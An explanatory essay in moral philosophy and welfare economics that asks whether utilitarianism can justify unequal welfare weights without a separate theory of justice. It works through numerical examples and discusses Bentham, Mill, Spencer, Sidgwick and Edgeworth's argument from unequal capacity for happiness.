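# Can utilitarianism give people unequal weights without a separate theory of justice?

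## What a welfare weight is and what it multiplies

Utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total happiness among everyone the choice affects. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill developed its classical form, and economists still use the sum of people's utilities as a standard measure of a society's welfare. Many readers consider the view fundamentally egalitarian because each person's happiness enters the sum on the same terms. But the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth argued in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), without adding a principle of justice, that some people get more happiness than others from the same resources, so a society that wants the greatest total must give those people more. His critics answer that unequal treatment always rests on some prior view of what people are owed, and some of them think the same of equal treatment.

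Utilitarianism may itself be a theory of justice. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, treat it as one, on the ground that a just society is a good society. The question is whether a utilitarian can justify giving people unequal weights using only the aim of maximising happiness and the facts about the people involved, or needs a second theory. The question is difficult partly because writers use the word "weight" for three different numbers.

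### Utility and the social total

In economics, "utility" can mean either how well off a person is or a number assigned to options so that the option a person prefers always has the higher number. The philosopher John Broome complains in *Lessons from economics* that economists switch between the two meanings. Utility in the second sense represents a person's preferences and need not measure how much good an option does anybody. Edgeworth and the classical utilitarians meant happiness, and uᵢ will stand for the happiness of person i.

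Happiness depends on what Edgeworth called means, "chiefly wealth as destined for consumption". Each addition to a person's means usually adds less happiness than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, compare a starving person, for whom ten cents' worth of bread makes a noticeable difference, with someone who consumes $500 worth of goods a day and would hardly notice another dollar.

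This pattern alone favors a good deal of equality. If everyone gets happiness from income in the same way, moving a dollar from a richer person to a poorer one adds more happiness than it removes, and total happiness is greatest when incomes are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* attributes this result to an empirical fact about how utility depends on income. Adding up people's happiness does not itself involve any aversion to unequal happiness.

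The weighted version of the sum is

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

where W is the social total and each aᵢ is a welfare weight, the number by which a person's happiness is multiplied before it joins the total. Weighted utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the largest W. Ordinary utilitarianism sets every weight at 1.

Adding up different people's happiness requires interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, called it "a mathematical absurdity" to maximise a sum of things that have no common measure. Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", which *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes in describing a long-standing split among economists. Yew-Kwang Ng, in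 *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that economists can do without such comparisons when they study demand, but not when they study distribution. Blackorby and colleagues explain that the sum requires only comparisons of gains and losses. A utilitarian must know whether A would gain more from a change than B would lose, but not which of the two is happier overall.

### Three numbers called weights

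A welfare weight, aᵢ, multiplies the happiness a person already has. If A's weight is 2 and B's is 1, one pleasure for A counts as much as two equal pleasures for B. Each person's weight stays the same however well or badly they fare. This distinguishes weighted utilitarianism from views on which happiness matters more when it goes to the badly off, whoever they are.

Capacity for happiness, kᵢ, comes in earlier, where means turn into happiness. A simple way to write it is

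uᵢ = kᵢ f(yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the person's share of means and f is a curve that rises ever more slowly. Wherever f is positive, a person whose k is 2 gets twice as much happiness from a given share as a person whose k is 1, and also twice as much from each further increment. Edgeworth's definition of greater capacity has the same two halves: more pleasure from the same amount of means, and more from the same addition to it. A statement about k is a claim about what a person is like, and it may be true or false. A choice of a is a decision about how much that person's happiness should count.

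Happiness has no agreed unit like the metre for length, so anyone who assigns a figure to uᵢ, person i's happiness, has to choose one. Choosing a smaller unit for one person makes all of that person's figures larger.

Capacity and welfare weight are easy to confuse. Alberto Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, writes Edgeworth's total as a sum of terms kᵢ(f(yᵢ) − f(βᵢ)), where βᵢ is the lowest level of stimulus that gives any pleasure, and describes it as a weighted sum with the capacities as weights. In the notation above, every a in that sum is 1. Baccini also holds that the formula builds in unequal consideration of people from the outset, and that Edgeworth's unequal shares come from the need to maximise welfare, not from an abstract principle of justice. But unequal consideration would be a difference in a, whereas a difference in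 k produces unequal shares through maximisation alone.

### Twelve units between two people

Suppose that A and B have twelve units of means to share and that f is the natural logarithm, so that uᵢ = kᵢ ln yᵢ. A small addition to someone's share then raises that person's happiness at the rate kᵢ/yᵢ and the social total at the rate aᵢkᵢ/yᵢ. As long as this rate is higher for A than for B, moving a little from B to A increases W. The process stops when the two rates are equal, which happens when the shares are proportional to aᵢkᵢ:

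yᵢ = 12 × aᵢkᵢ ÷ (the sum of a × k over both people).

If A and B have the same capacity and the same welfare weight, each gets six. According to Baccini, Edgeworth took inspiration from the German psychologist Gustav Fechner, who likened the distribution of happiness to dividing a number such as 12 into two parts with the largest possible product. For 12, the parts are 6 and 6, and their product is 36. Maximizing the product of two numbers also maximizes the sum of their logarithms, so Fechner's puzzle and the even split of means are the same calculation.

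If A has a capacity of 2 and B a capacity of 1, and their welfare weights are equal, A gets eight units and B gets four. An even split would give rates of 2/6 for A and 1/6 for B, but at eight and four both rates are 1/4. If both capacities are 1 instead, and A has a welfare weight of 2 and B a weight of 1, A again gets eight and B four, because only the product of a and k enters the formula.

Anyone who saw only the shares could not tell these cases apart. The amounts of happiness do differ:

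| Capacity of A and B | Welfare weight of A and B | Division that maximises W | Total happiness (unweighted) at that division | Total happiness (unweighted) at six each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 6 and 6 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 8 and 4 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 8 and 4 | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 6 and 6 | 5.38 | 5.38 |

The eight-and-four division produces more happiness than an even split if A has the greater capacity, but less if A and B are alike and A merely has the greater welfare weight. So someone who cares only about the amount of happiness has reason to favour the division in the first case and oppose it in the second. An even split can also fall short. In the bottom row, B's double weight cancels A's double capacity, so the shares are equal and total happiness is 0.17 lower than it could have been.

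These proportions depend on f being the logarithm. If f were the square root, capacities of 2 for A and 1 for B would give A 9.6 units and B 2.4. If happiness rose linearly with means, A would get everything. Each person's share therefore depends on how quickly marginal utility falls, as well as on capacities and weights.

### Why weights need units

In the earlier case, A and B are identical and each receives six. If we now record A's happiness in half-units, every figure for A doubles, although A feels exactly as before. The sum becomes 2 ln y for A plus ln y for B, which is largest when A gets eight and B gets four. To restore the even split, we have to halve A's welfare weight. Multiplying uᵢ by any positive number has the same effect on W as multiplying aᵢ by that number. So "A and B have equal weight" means nothing until we specify how a unit of A's happiness compares with a unit of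 B's.

The choice of utility scale can decide a policy. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) contains an example with two groups and two options, one of which counts as zero for everybody. In the first group, nine tenths of the people gain 1 from the other option and one tenth lose 1. In the second group, three tenths gain 1 and seven tenths lose 1. The group averages are 0.8 and −0.4, which add up to 0.4, so the option wins. If the second group's utilities are multiplied by three, its average becomes −1.2, the sum becomes −0.4, and the option loses. Everybody's preferences stay the same, so no record of people's choices could reveal which scale is right. According to the paper, the choice of scale is entirely up to the planner or analyst.

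Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, show that the difficulty can remain even when a common unit exists, because people's preferences may allow several common units, and different units generally lead to different utilitarian rankings. Choosing among the units then requires some further economic or ethical basis.

Capacity depends on units just as much as welfare weights do. The claim that A's k is twice B's, so that A gets twice as much happiness from the same means, has no content without a common unit of happiness. Edgeworth explicitly took it as an axiom that an amount of pleasure in one sentient being can be equated with an amount in another. Without that axiom, there is no difference between a person with a large capacity for happiness and a person whose happiness is recorded in small units, so the factual case for giving A eight units fails.

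### Supporting weights

On a graph with A's happiness on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, each way of dividing the twelve units is a point. The points form a curve that slopes down to the right and bulges outward. This curve is called the utility frontier, and from any point on it, neither person can gain unless the other loses.

Points on the graph with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line that slopes downward, and the weights determine how steep it is. With equal weights, the line falls one step for each step to the right, and with a weight of 2 on A and 1 on B, it falls two. Moving the line outward without changing its slope increases the weighted sum, so the last point where it touches the frontier has the largest weighted sum for those weights. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes this as the point where the slope of the frontier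 corresponds to the weights.

The procedure also works in reverse. If we lay the ruler along the curve at any point on the frontier, we can read that point's supporting weights off the ruler's slope. When A and B have equal capacities and f is the logarithm, these weights are proportional to the shares. If A gets eight units and B gets four, the supporting weights are 2 and 1. If A gets eleven and B gets one, they are 11 and 1, and if A gets one and B gets eleven, they are 1 and 11.

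Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe the general result as well known in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*. If the set of attainable utilities is closed and convex, every outcome from which nobody can gain without someone else losing maximises some weighted sum of utilities with nonnegative weights. Convexity corresponds to the frontier's outward bulge. If the frontier had a dent, the ruler would rest on either side of it and never reach the bottom. There are no dents when the means are divisible and have diminishing marginal utility, or when lotteries over all the outcomes are allowed.

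At the ends of the frontier, a supporting weight may be zero. Che and colleagues give an example in which the only weights that support a certain point are 1 for one person and 0 for the other. The second person's happiness then doesn't count, so the sum is the same at that point as at others that are equally good for the first person but worse for the second. They solve this by maximising in rounds and including the second person's happiness in a later round.

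A weighted sum therefore rules out waste but, if the weights can be chosen freely, little else. Defenders of aristocracy and of strict equality can each correctly present their favoured distribution as the maximum of some weighted sum. So a proof that social welfare must be a weighted sum, such as the one the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, does not by itself support any particular distribution.

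Weights have content when someone fixes them in advance and sticks to them. Suppose two people have equal capacities and weights of 2 and 1. If the means to be divided increase to 24 units, whoever adopted those weights must accept a division of 16 and 8, whether or not it looks attractive. But if someone derives the weights from a distribution they already favour, citing the weights to defend that distribution is circular.

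### A test for an external theory of justice

An external theory of justice is a principle about what people are owed that does not follow from the aim of maximising happiness together with the facts. A set of weights depends on such a theory if someone who knew the facts and accepted only that more happiness is better could not arrive at those weights.

Sidgwick pointed out that the same total happiness can be distributed among the same people in many ways. Three units for A and one for B make four, as do two for each. The aim of maximising happiness gives no reason to prefer either distribution, so Sidgwick thought utilitarians had to add "some principle of Just or Right distribution". His principle only breaks ties between outcomes with equal total happiness. A welfare weight of 2 for A can also favour an outcome with less total happiness, as it did when A and B had equal capacities.

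By this test, giving A eight units for having twice B's capacity needs no external theory, provided that capacities are facts and somebody knows them, but giving A eight units for having twice B's welfare weight does need one. A might have the larger weight because A has earned more, outranks B, or has a prior claim to the means, and each of these reasons is a view about what A is owed. Supporting weights also fail the test if their only source is a distribution chosen beforehand. A unit of measurement passes if some fact about happiness singles it out and fails otherwise.

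Whether shares pass the test therefore depends largely on what counts as a fact. If Arrow is right that interpersonal comparisons have no meaning, there is no fact about whose capacity is greater, and capacity-based shares fail like the others. Shares that pass the test need no theory of justice, but they may still be unjust.

The same question applies to equal weights. Blackorby and colleagues derive the unweighted sum from two conditions. One is that an outcome is better if everyone is happier in it. The other, which they call incremental equity, is that a given gain in happiness is equally good whoever receives it. It is disputable whether someone who accepts only that more happiness is better has already accepted incremental equity.

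## Whether counting everyone equally is part of adding up happiness

The best-known statement of equal welfare weights is the slogan "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Mill quoted it in *Utilitarianism* (1861) as Bentham's dictum, but Crossley (1990), in *Utilitarianism, Rights and Equality*, could not find those exact words in Bentham. According to Guidi, in *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, the only similar passage is in the *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, which the young Mill edited under Bentham's guidance. The slogan could suggest equal votes, equal incomes or equal happiness, but in the notation above it means every aᵢ is 1. Philosophers have disagreed since 1850 about whether equal weighting is a principle of justice or simply part of adding up happiness.

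### Bentham's benevolent observer

Bentham set out the idea in *Essai sur la représentation*, which he wrote at the outbreak of the French Revolution. His first axiom gives everyone "an equal right to all the happiness that his nature is capable of". He thought the idea of a right obscure, so he restated the axiom without it. He imagined a superior being who takes pleasure in people's well-being and has no personal interest in preferring one of them to another. This being would be as glad to add to one person's happiness as to anyone else's. It would value equal amounts of happiness equally, and larger amounts in proportion to their size.

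Guidi separates two ideas in the passage. Anonymity means that it makes no difference whose happiness it is, and proportionality means that happiness counts according to its amount. Suppose one outcome gives A three units of happiness and B one, and another gives A one and B three. Under anonymity, these outcomes are equally good. With a welfare weight of 2 on A and 1 on B, the first would score 7 and the second 5, so anonymity rules out those weights and every other unequal pair.

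Anonymity alone does not lead to a simple sum, though. Someone could take the square root of each person's happiness before adding, so that gains to the badly off count for more. Three units for one person and one for the other would then score 2.73, whoever had the three, while two units each would score 2.83. This rule satisfies anonymity, yet it gives the even outcome a higher score even though both outcomes contain four units. Only proportionality excludes it. A utilitarian needs anonymity to rule out privileges for particular people and proportionality to rule out extra concern for whoever is worse off.

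Bentham's equal right is also proportional to capacity, so it does not guarantee equal happiness. If A is capable of twice as much happiness as B, an equal right to all the happiness each is capable of entitles A to twice as much. Bentham presumed that people's capacities were equal, so he seldom had to face this consequence, which Edgeworth later embraced.

Bentham's benevolent being does not prove that welfare weights should be equal. Bentham describes it as caring about well-being and having no favourites, but to get equal weights he also needs it to care about nothing else. An observer could have no personal interest in anyone and still count the happiness of virtuous people double. Guidi doubts that Bentham meant the being as a foundation for morality at all, and reads it as a metaphor that stresses how general the rule is.

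### Spencer's objection and Mill's reply

Herbert Spencer argued in *Social Statics* (1850) that supporters of the greatest-happiness principle assume, without noticing, that all men have equal claims to happiness. He wrote a dialogue in which a patrician questions a plebeian who wants the government to aim at the greatest happiness. In his example, a hundred plebeians want one policy, ninety-nine patricians want the opposite, and each person would gain the same amount of happiness from getting their way. The plebeian agrees that the hundred should win. The patrician replies that he must then be assuming a plebeian's happiness is as important as a patrician's. When the patrician asks who told him so, the plebeian can only answer that he feels it.

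A small change in the weights is enough to reverse the result. If each patrician had a welfare weight of 1.02, the ninety-nine would score just under 101 and beat the hundred, so the plebeian needs a reason to reject even that slight advantage. Spencer wanted to show that Bentham's principle depended on a "moral sense", which Bentham had mocked other philosophers for appealing to. He was not defending the patricians. Liberty Matters' *Did Herbert Spencer Misrepresent Benthamite Utilitarianism?* (2014) quotes him recalling that, when he wrote the book, he knew Bentham only as the promulgator of the greatest-happiness principle. He could not have known that Bentham had put an equal right to happiness in his first axiom, because the manuscript was not published until 1901.

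Mill took up the objection in the chapter of *Utilitarianism* on justice. He wrote that the greatest-happiness principle would be "a mere form of words", with no rational meaning, if we did not give equal importance to any two people's happiness of the same degree, after making "proper allowance" for differences in kind. In a footnote, he replied to Spencer that utilitarians suppose that "equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable", whether the same person or different people feel them, rather than that people have equal rights to happiness. Mill called this claim about equal amounts "the very principle itself", not a premise behind it, because he took "happiness" and "desirable" to be synonymous. If the principle presupposes anything, he added, it is only that the truths of arithmetic apply to happiness as they do to all other measurable quantities.

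Spencer wrote to Mill to object to being called an anti-utilitarian, since he too regarded happiness as the ultimate end of morality. Liberty Matters' *It's All There in Social Statics* (2014) shows that Mill changed the footnote for the 1863 printing. Mill first wrote that Spencer denied utility could be the foundation of right, then that he denied only that it was a sufficient guide to right. Mill also added a summary of Spencer's letter, but the summary is about how to find out which actions produce happiness and doesn't change the argument about equal weights.

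Mill was correct to object to the word "right", and "equally desirable" describes the utilitarian assumption better. In Spencer's example, the ninety-nine patricians lose although each has an equal claim to happiness. Their claim only ensures that their happiness is counted. A right usually protects its holder in at least some cases where other people would gain more by overriding it. As Crossley notes, no interest has this protection when the aim is to maximise the total.

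The appeal to arithmetic is weaker, because 2u_A + u_B is as consistent with arithmetic as u_A + u_B. Mill's comparison with other measurable quantities is a better argument, and it succeeds. Suppose a postal clerk adds up the weight of a sack of parcels but counts every kilogram of A's parcel twice. The clerk may add correctly, but the result is not the weight of the sack. In the same way, 2u_A + u_B is not A and B's total happiness. So anyone who aims at the greatest amount of happiness, and has a common unit to measure it in, has already accepted equal weights and needs no further premise about rights.

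This does not explain why the amount of happiness should be the aim. The clerk could instead add up the postage, charging double for A's parcel, and get a sensible total of something else. Spencer's patrician could say he wants to maximise a weighted total of that kind. Mill would answer that more happiness simply means more of what is desirable. But then the patrician would be making a mistake about language, like someone who thinks a kilogram of lead is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. He seems instead to understand what happiness is and to hold an objectionable view about whose happiness is worth promoting.

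Mill thought the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral sentiments more valuable than other pleasures, and not only because they were greater in amount. This also makes it hard for him to rely on arithmetic, because he gives different weights to equal amounts of happiness and arithmetic does not rule that out. These weights attach to kinds of pleasure rather than to people, so they respect anonymity. But they violate proportionality, and, as Guidi observes, a utilitarian observer would give more consideration to people who enjoy higher pleasures, other things being equal.

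Mill accepted that equal weighting was connected to justice. In the same chapter he calls impartiality "the highest abstract standard of social and distributive justice", and he infers that everyone has "an equal claim to all the means of happiness", within limits that the general interest sets. But he denied that utilitarians had borrowed the standard from outside utilitarianism. His inference from an equal claim to happiness to an equal claim to its means also requires people to have equal capacities.

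### Sidgwick's axiom and the problem of ties

Sidgwick based equal weights on two principles he took to be self-evident, rather than on the meaning of "desirable". The first is that one individual's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there are special grounds for expecting more good in one case than in the other. The second is that a rational being should aim at good in general and not just at some part of it. From these he concluded that each of us ought to regard anyone else's good as much as our own, except where we judge it to be smaller, or less certain to be known or attained. These exceptions concern only amounts and probabilities, so a patrician's good gets no extra weight because of his rank.

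Sidgwick classed this conclusion under benevolence and had a separate axiom for justice. It says that if it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it cannot be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are different individuals. Some difference in their natures or circumstances has to justify it. This axiom requires consistency but not equal weights. An aristocrat who wants a weight of 2 for everyone with a title, and who would accept a weight of 1 if he lost his own, treats like cases alike. To reject his proposal, Sidgwick needs the axiom about the universe, under which titles don't matter.

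Sidgwick concedes a good deal to Spencer. Spencer's plebeian relied on an intuition, and Sidgwick agreed that a utilitarian needs one, although he regarded his as an insight of reason and not a feeling. In the preface to his second edition he wrote that it supplied "the rational basis" he had long found missing in Bentham's utilitarianism. He also thought it no more certain than the opposing principle that it is reasonable to pursue one's own happiness. If an egoist can be reasonable, then A's happiness may be desirable for A without being equally desirable for everybody, so Mill's equation of "happiness" with "desirable" does not establish equal weights. Sidgwick's axiom does establish them, but only as a claim about the importance of people's good, not about what anyone owes them.

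The principle of distribution that Sidgwick added for ties is more clearly a principle of justice. He chose "pure equality" because he thought it was the only principle that needs no special justification, since it is reasonable to treat people alike if there is no apparent reason to treat them differently. Guidi points out that Sidgwick uses Bentham's formula for this principle in one chapter, but says in another that the formula may merely make the ultimate end precise by fixing how much each person's happiness counts. Breaking ties equally and weighting people equally are separate rules. Three units of happiness for A and one for B tie with two units each only if A and B have equal weights. If A had a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1, the outcomes would score 7 and 6, and there would be no tie for pure equality to break.

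Sidgwick expected ties to come up fairly often, since we can rarely measure happiness exactly and rough estimates miss small differences. Choosing the more equal distribution doesn't always break a tie. If A and B would get the same pleasure from a single concert ticket, giving it to A is just as unequal as giving it to B. The philosopher James Griffin, whom Crossley cites, adds a third step for such cases, which is to give people equal chances of well-being, here by tossing a coin for the ticket.

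Guidi thinks Mill was right and that Sidgwick's extra principle is unnecessary. When people have equal capacities and marginal utility diminishes, only the equal division gives the greatest total, as with A and B's twelve units, so no tie arises. But this depends on the means being divisible, and the concert ticket is not. The absence of ties also doesn't settle which weights are correct, because a weight of 2 on A still gives exactly one best division, with eight units for A and four for B.

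### Places where happiness occurs, or people who matter equally

Whether equal weighting is a judgement of justice depends on why someone wants the greatest total. In *Non-Consequentialist Utilitarianism*, Eyal (2014) argues that the classical definitions of utilitarianism leave this open, because they identify right conduct with promoting happiness without adding that more happiness always makes for a better outcome. Eyal imagines a judge deciding whether to punish an evil assassin who is now quadriplegic. Punishment would deter and comfort nobody, so it would only reduce happiness. The judge believes the world would be better if the assassin got what she deserved, but also that one should always maximise utility, and so sets her free, perhaps out of compassion. The judge's reason for maximising happiness is not that it produces the best outcome. Others might maximise happiness because they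 think they owe everyone equal respect and concern.

The political philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes two versions of utilitarianism. One is a theory of what is good, in which happiness makes states of affairs valuable and we should bring about the most valuable state we can. People are the places where happiness occurs, much as fields are the places where wheat grows, and a farmer who wants the largest harvest has no reason to count one field's bushels twice. The other is a theory of equal consideration, in which people matter and matter equally, so their interests deserve equal weight. The right act is still the one with the greatest total, but that total is a by-product of treating people fairly.

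The versions can lead to different conclusions when our choices affect how many people will exist. A hundred people with 10 units of happiness each have 1,000 units in total, while two hundred people with 5.1 each have 1,020, so someone who simply wants the most happiness should prefer the larger population. Someone who starts from equal consideration need not, because if the extra people never exist, we have not failed to consider anyone's interests.

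The philosopher R. M. Hare defended the second version. He asked us to imagine ourselves in the position of each person an action affects, and to treat each person's point of view as our own. We would then be choosing for all these selves at once, and Hare thought the rational choice would satisfy their preferences as fully as possible overall. He found it hard to see what else equal consideration could mean.

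John Mackie replied that equal consideration could mean several other things. After imagining ourselves in everyone's position, we might guarantee each person a fair start in life, or do whatever is best for the worst-placed person. Suppose one policy gives A ten units and B one, and another gives A five and B four. Hare's method favours the first because its total is higher, 11 against 9, while concern for the worst-placed person favours the second. Both methods treat A and B alike and would give the corresponding answer if the two changed places. So equal consideration implies Bentham's anonymity but not his proportionality. Hare gets proportionality by having us choose for many people as if they were all ourselves. Rawls objected to this step, arguing that people are separate.

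Kymlicka thinks that only the version based on equal consideration is really a moral theory. He argues that moral duties are owed to somebody, and that we cannot owe anything to a state of affairs. If we owe it to people to maximise happiness, that must be because we owe them equal consideration, which is the second version. But this argument assumes that every moral duty is owed to someone, and Mill thought that was true only of duties of justice. A duty of justice corresponds to a right held by a particular person, whereas generosity can be a duty even though nobody in particular has a right to it. A duty to produce as much happiness as possible could be of the same kind as generosity, and equal weighting would then be part of beneficence, which is roughly where Sidgwick put it. Kurt Baier, whom Crossley also cites, rejects the second version. He argues that a real concern for equal regard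 cannot be fundamental to utilitarianism, because it would clash with the commitment to maximise.

If utilitarianism is a theory of the good, giving A's welfare a weight of 2 is a miscount, because it counts A's happiness twice. Anyone who defends that weight has to claim that A's happiness has a value beyond its amount. They might say that A deserves more, which is a view about what A is owed. Or, like an admirer of Nietzsche, they might say that A's life is finer or more creative than B's. This second claim is about excellence and need not involve justice, but neither claim follows from the aim of maximising happiness.

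If utilitarianism is a theory of equal consideration, the weight of 2 contradicts its first premise, and only a rival view of how much people matter could justify that weight. In that case, Spencer is right that equal weights rest on a prior view of what people are owed. But the theory starts from that view, so this kind of utilitarian already has a theory of justice and does not need a second one. Both kinds of utilitarian can still give A eight of the twelve units if A has twice B's capacity, because every welfare weight remains at 1.

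They can disagree about people who want others to count for less. Suppose a medical treatment would give A three units of happiness, but five neighbours who despise A would each lose one unit if A got it. With every weight at 1, treating A lowers the total by two. Someone who cares only about the amount of happiness counts the neighbours' displeasure like any other, so if there are no further effects, A does not get the treatment. Hare also counted every rational preference, including unfair ones. But the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a theory founded on treating people as equals cannot give weight to a preference that someone else be treated as less than an equal. If we leave out the neighbours' displeasure, A gets the treatment. This gives that displeasure a weight of zero, while the neighbours' other pleasures and pains keep their full weight.

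## Edgeworth's derivation of unequal shares from unequal capacity for happiness

Edgeworth, like Mill, counted a unit of happiness the same whoever felt it, but he denied that a utilitarian should therefore give everyone equal means. He argued this in *New and Old Methods of Ethics* (1877) and again in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), both written before he knew much economics. He published the second in the journal *Mind* and reprinted it in 1881 in *Mathematical Psychics*, the book economists now know him for. Kaminitz (2013), in *Economics and Ethics under the Same Umbrella*, describes the project as an attempt to make utilitarianism as scientific as possible during a dispute among three camps in moral philosophy. Edgeworth drew the science mainly from theories of evolution and from psychophysics, the study of how sensations grow with the stimulus that causes them.

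### The pleasure function of 1877

Edgeworth's problem in 1877 was how to divide a fixed quantity of stimulus among a given set of sentient beings so that they feel the most pleasure in total. He then restated it for the means to stimulus, such as wealth and power. Each being's pleasure is one term of the sum that Baccini gives:

π = k(f(y) − f(β)),

where y is now the stimulus the being receives and β is the threshold at which its pleasure begins. Fechner had used the logarithm for f, but Yee (2024), in *Edgeworth's mathematization of social well-being*, notes that Edgeworth accepted any function of that general shape. If f is the natural logarithm and β is 1, the formula becomes k ln y, which is the function already used for A and B. One unit of means is then the point of zero happiness, because ln 1 = 0.

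A working version of Kaminitz's article, *Economics and Ethics meet under the same umbrella*, traces the idea of unequal capacities to Spencer. Edgeworth quoted Spencer's view that emotions grow stronger as evolution advances, because complex emotions build on simpler feelings and add to them. The patrician Spencer had invented had no argument for a larger weight, but Spencer's view of emotions allowed Edgeworth to give the patrician a larger share without giving him a larger weight.

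Edgeworth solved the problem in four cases, which Baccini sorts by whether the beings have the same capacity and whether they have the same threshold. Beings with equal capacities get equal shares of means, and when capacities differ, those with more "felicific power" get larger shares. Yee varies the stimulus instead of the threshold, but Edgeworth is distributing the stimulus, so Baccini's version fits the formula better.

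Changing either person's threshold does not change the best division between A and B. If both have a capacity of 1 and B's threshold rises from 1 to 2, B is less happy at every share, but another unit of means adds as much to B's happiness as before, because f(β) is a fixed deduction. The best division is still six each. If A's capacity is 2, the best division is eight for A and four for B, whatever the thresholds.

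This assumes that both of them must receive something. Edgeworth imposed that condition in one version of the problem and dropped it in another. Without it, the threshold alone can determine who receives anything. Suppose that both capacities are again 1, B's threshold is 4, and a being who receives nothing feels nothing. Giving each of them six units produces happiness of 1.79 for A and 0.41 for B, a total of 2.20. Giving all twelve units to A produces 2.48. So B should get nothing, despite having the same capacity as A, because B's threshold is higher.

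Edgeworth compared sentient beings to lamps of different power. The utilitarian has to decide which lamps to light and how much fuel to give each. He added that much of the fuel goes into building and repairing the lamps. Yee reads the image as a defence of the elite, whom the less capable are supposed to maintain. But a brilliant lamp may also need so much upkeep that its fuel would be better used elsewhere. Edgeworth thought a hundred philosophers would be happier in total than a hundred capuchin monkeys, but he suspected that the food for a hundred monkeys would not feed even twenty philosophers. If so, giving the food to philosophers would produce more happiness only if each was more than five times as happy as a monkey. He concluded that the earth should go to "a happy middle class" rather than to a cultivated few or a vast proletariat.

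### Handing out means one increment at a time

In *The Hedonical Calculus*, Edgeworth derives the same rule in steps that require no calculus. He starts from his axiom that all pleasures are commensurable, with the smallest perceptible increase as the unit. He then postulates that equal additions to a person's means bring less and less additional pleasure. He supports this with everyday experience, experiments on the senses, and the psychologist Alexander Bain's observation that people grow accustomed to repeated pleasures.

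Everyone begins with just enough to reach zero happiness. Edgeworth hands out the rest in small increments, each to whoever will gain most from it. A, with a capacity of 2, and B, with a capacity of 1, therefore start with one unit each, and ten remain. A's happiness is rising at a rate of 2 per unit and B's at a rate of 1, so A gets every increment until A has two units, when A's rate falls to 1, the same as B's. If A went on receiving everything, A's rate would drop below B's, so A gets two of the other nine units for every one B gets, which gives A six more and B three.

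| Means handed out so far | A's share | B's share | Rate at which A's happiness rises | Rate at which B's happiness rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If there were ten people like A, Edgeworth would give to all ten before giving to any B. He would also keep the ten shares equal, since each increment makes the person who receives it a worse candidate for the next. The procedure therefore produces equality among the equally capable and inequality between them and everyone else.

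At the end A has 4.16 units of happiness and B has 1.39, exactly a third as much. With six units of means each, B would have had half as much happiness as A. The less capable person is therefore worse off both because they get less happiness from the same means and because they receive fewer means. Edgeworth accepted this openly, writing that the more capable "shall take more means, more happiness".

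A would get the larger share even if f were not the logarithm. If A would gain more than B from the next increment whenever their shares are equal, moving some means from B to A would always increase total happiness over an equal division.

The postulate of diminishing returns matters more, because all the equality in Edgeworth's theory comes from it. Edgeworth considered the objection that extra money can open up new pleasures, such as travel, rather than repeat old ones, so that pleasure might for a while rise faster as means increase. He replied that inequality would then be greater, and that even people of equal capacity might not all get the same. He was right. If the happiness of two identical people rose with the square of their means, splitting twelve units equally would produce 36 + 36 = 72, while giving all twelve to one of them would produce 144.

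Edgeworth defined a person with greater capacity for happiness as one who gets more happiness from the same means and also more from each addition to them, but he admitted that someone might have only one of these advantages. Some people may draw great happiness from affection and virtue, which cost little, while others are less happy at every level of means but gain more from each addition. Suppose A's happiness is 5 + ln y and B's is 2 ln y, where y is each person's share of the twelve units. A is happier than B when their shares are equal, yet B should get eight units and A four, because from equal shares another unit adds twice as much to B's happiness as to A's. Edgeworth said that in such cases the increments would govern the distribution of means, and the totals would mainly govern population.

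Edgeworth asked a similar trick question about fuel in *Mathematical Psychics*. One engine is more efficient than another if it produces more total energy whenever both consume the same amount of fuel. The more efficient engine should not always get more fuel, because it can produce more in total and still gain less from the next gallon. Likewise, to show that the cultivated should be richer, Edgeworth had to show that they gain more happiness from an extra pound, not just that they are happier or have finer pleasures.

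### Famine

Edgeworth first worked out the shares with a guaranteed minimum, then without one. He thought that without the guarantee some shares might fall below the point of zero happiness, but not far below it, since "excessive physical privations cannot be counter-balanced by any superfluity of refined pleasures". He argued that if having nothing is infinitely painful, the shares become equal as the supply shrinks. He therefore held that in a famine even people with unequal capacities for happiness should get the same share, leaving aside later effects such as those on posterity.

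The example of A and B meets Edgeworth's assumption, because ln y falls without limit as y approaches zero. With 12 units, A gets 8 and B gets 4. With 3 units they get 2 and 1, and with 1.5 units they get 1 and 0.5. The gap shrinks from 4 units to 1 and then to 0.5, but A still has twice as much as B, which is hardly equality. Edgeworth's proof concerned a curve that plots shares against capacity. In this example, the curve flattens into a horizontal line only because everyone's share shrinks to zero.

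The ratio persists because k multiplies misery as well as pleasure. With half a unit each, B's happiness would be −0.69 and A's −1.39, so hunger is twice as bad for A. If capacity magnified only pleasures, and privation hurt A and B alike, the best division of one and a half units would be 0.75 each. It is reasonable to believe that hunger hurts both alike, but this is a further claim about human nature and does not follow from the infinite pain of having nothing.

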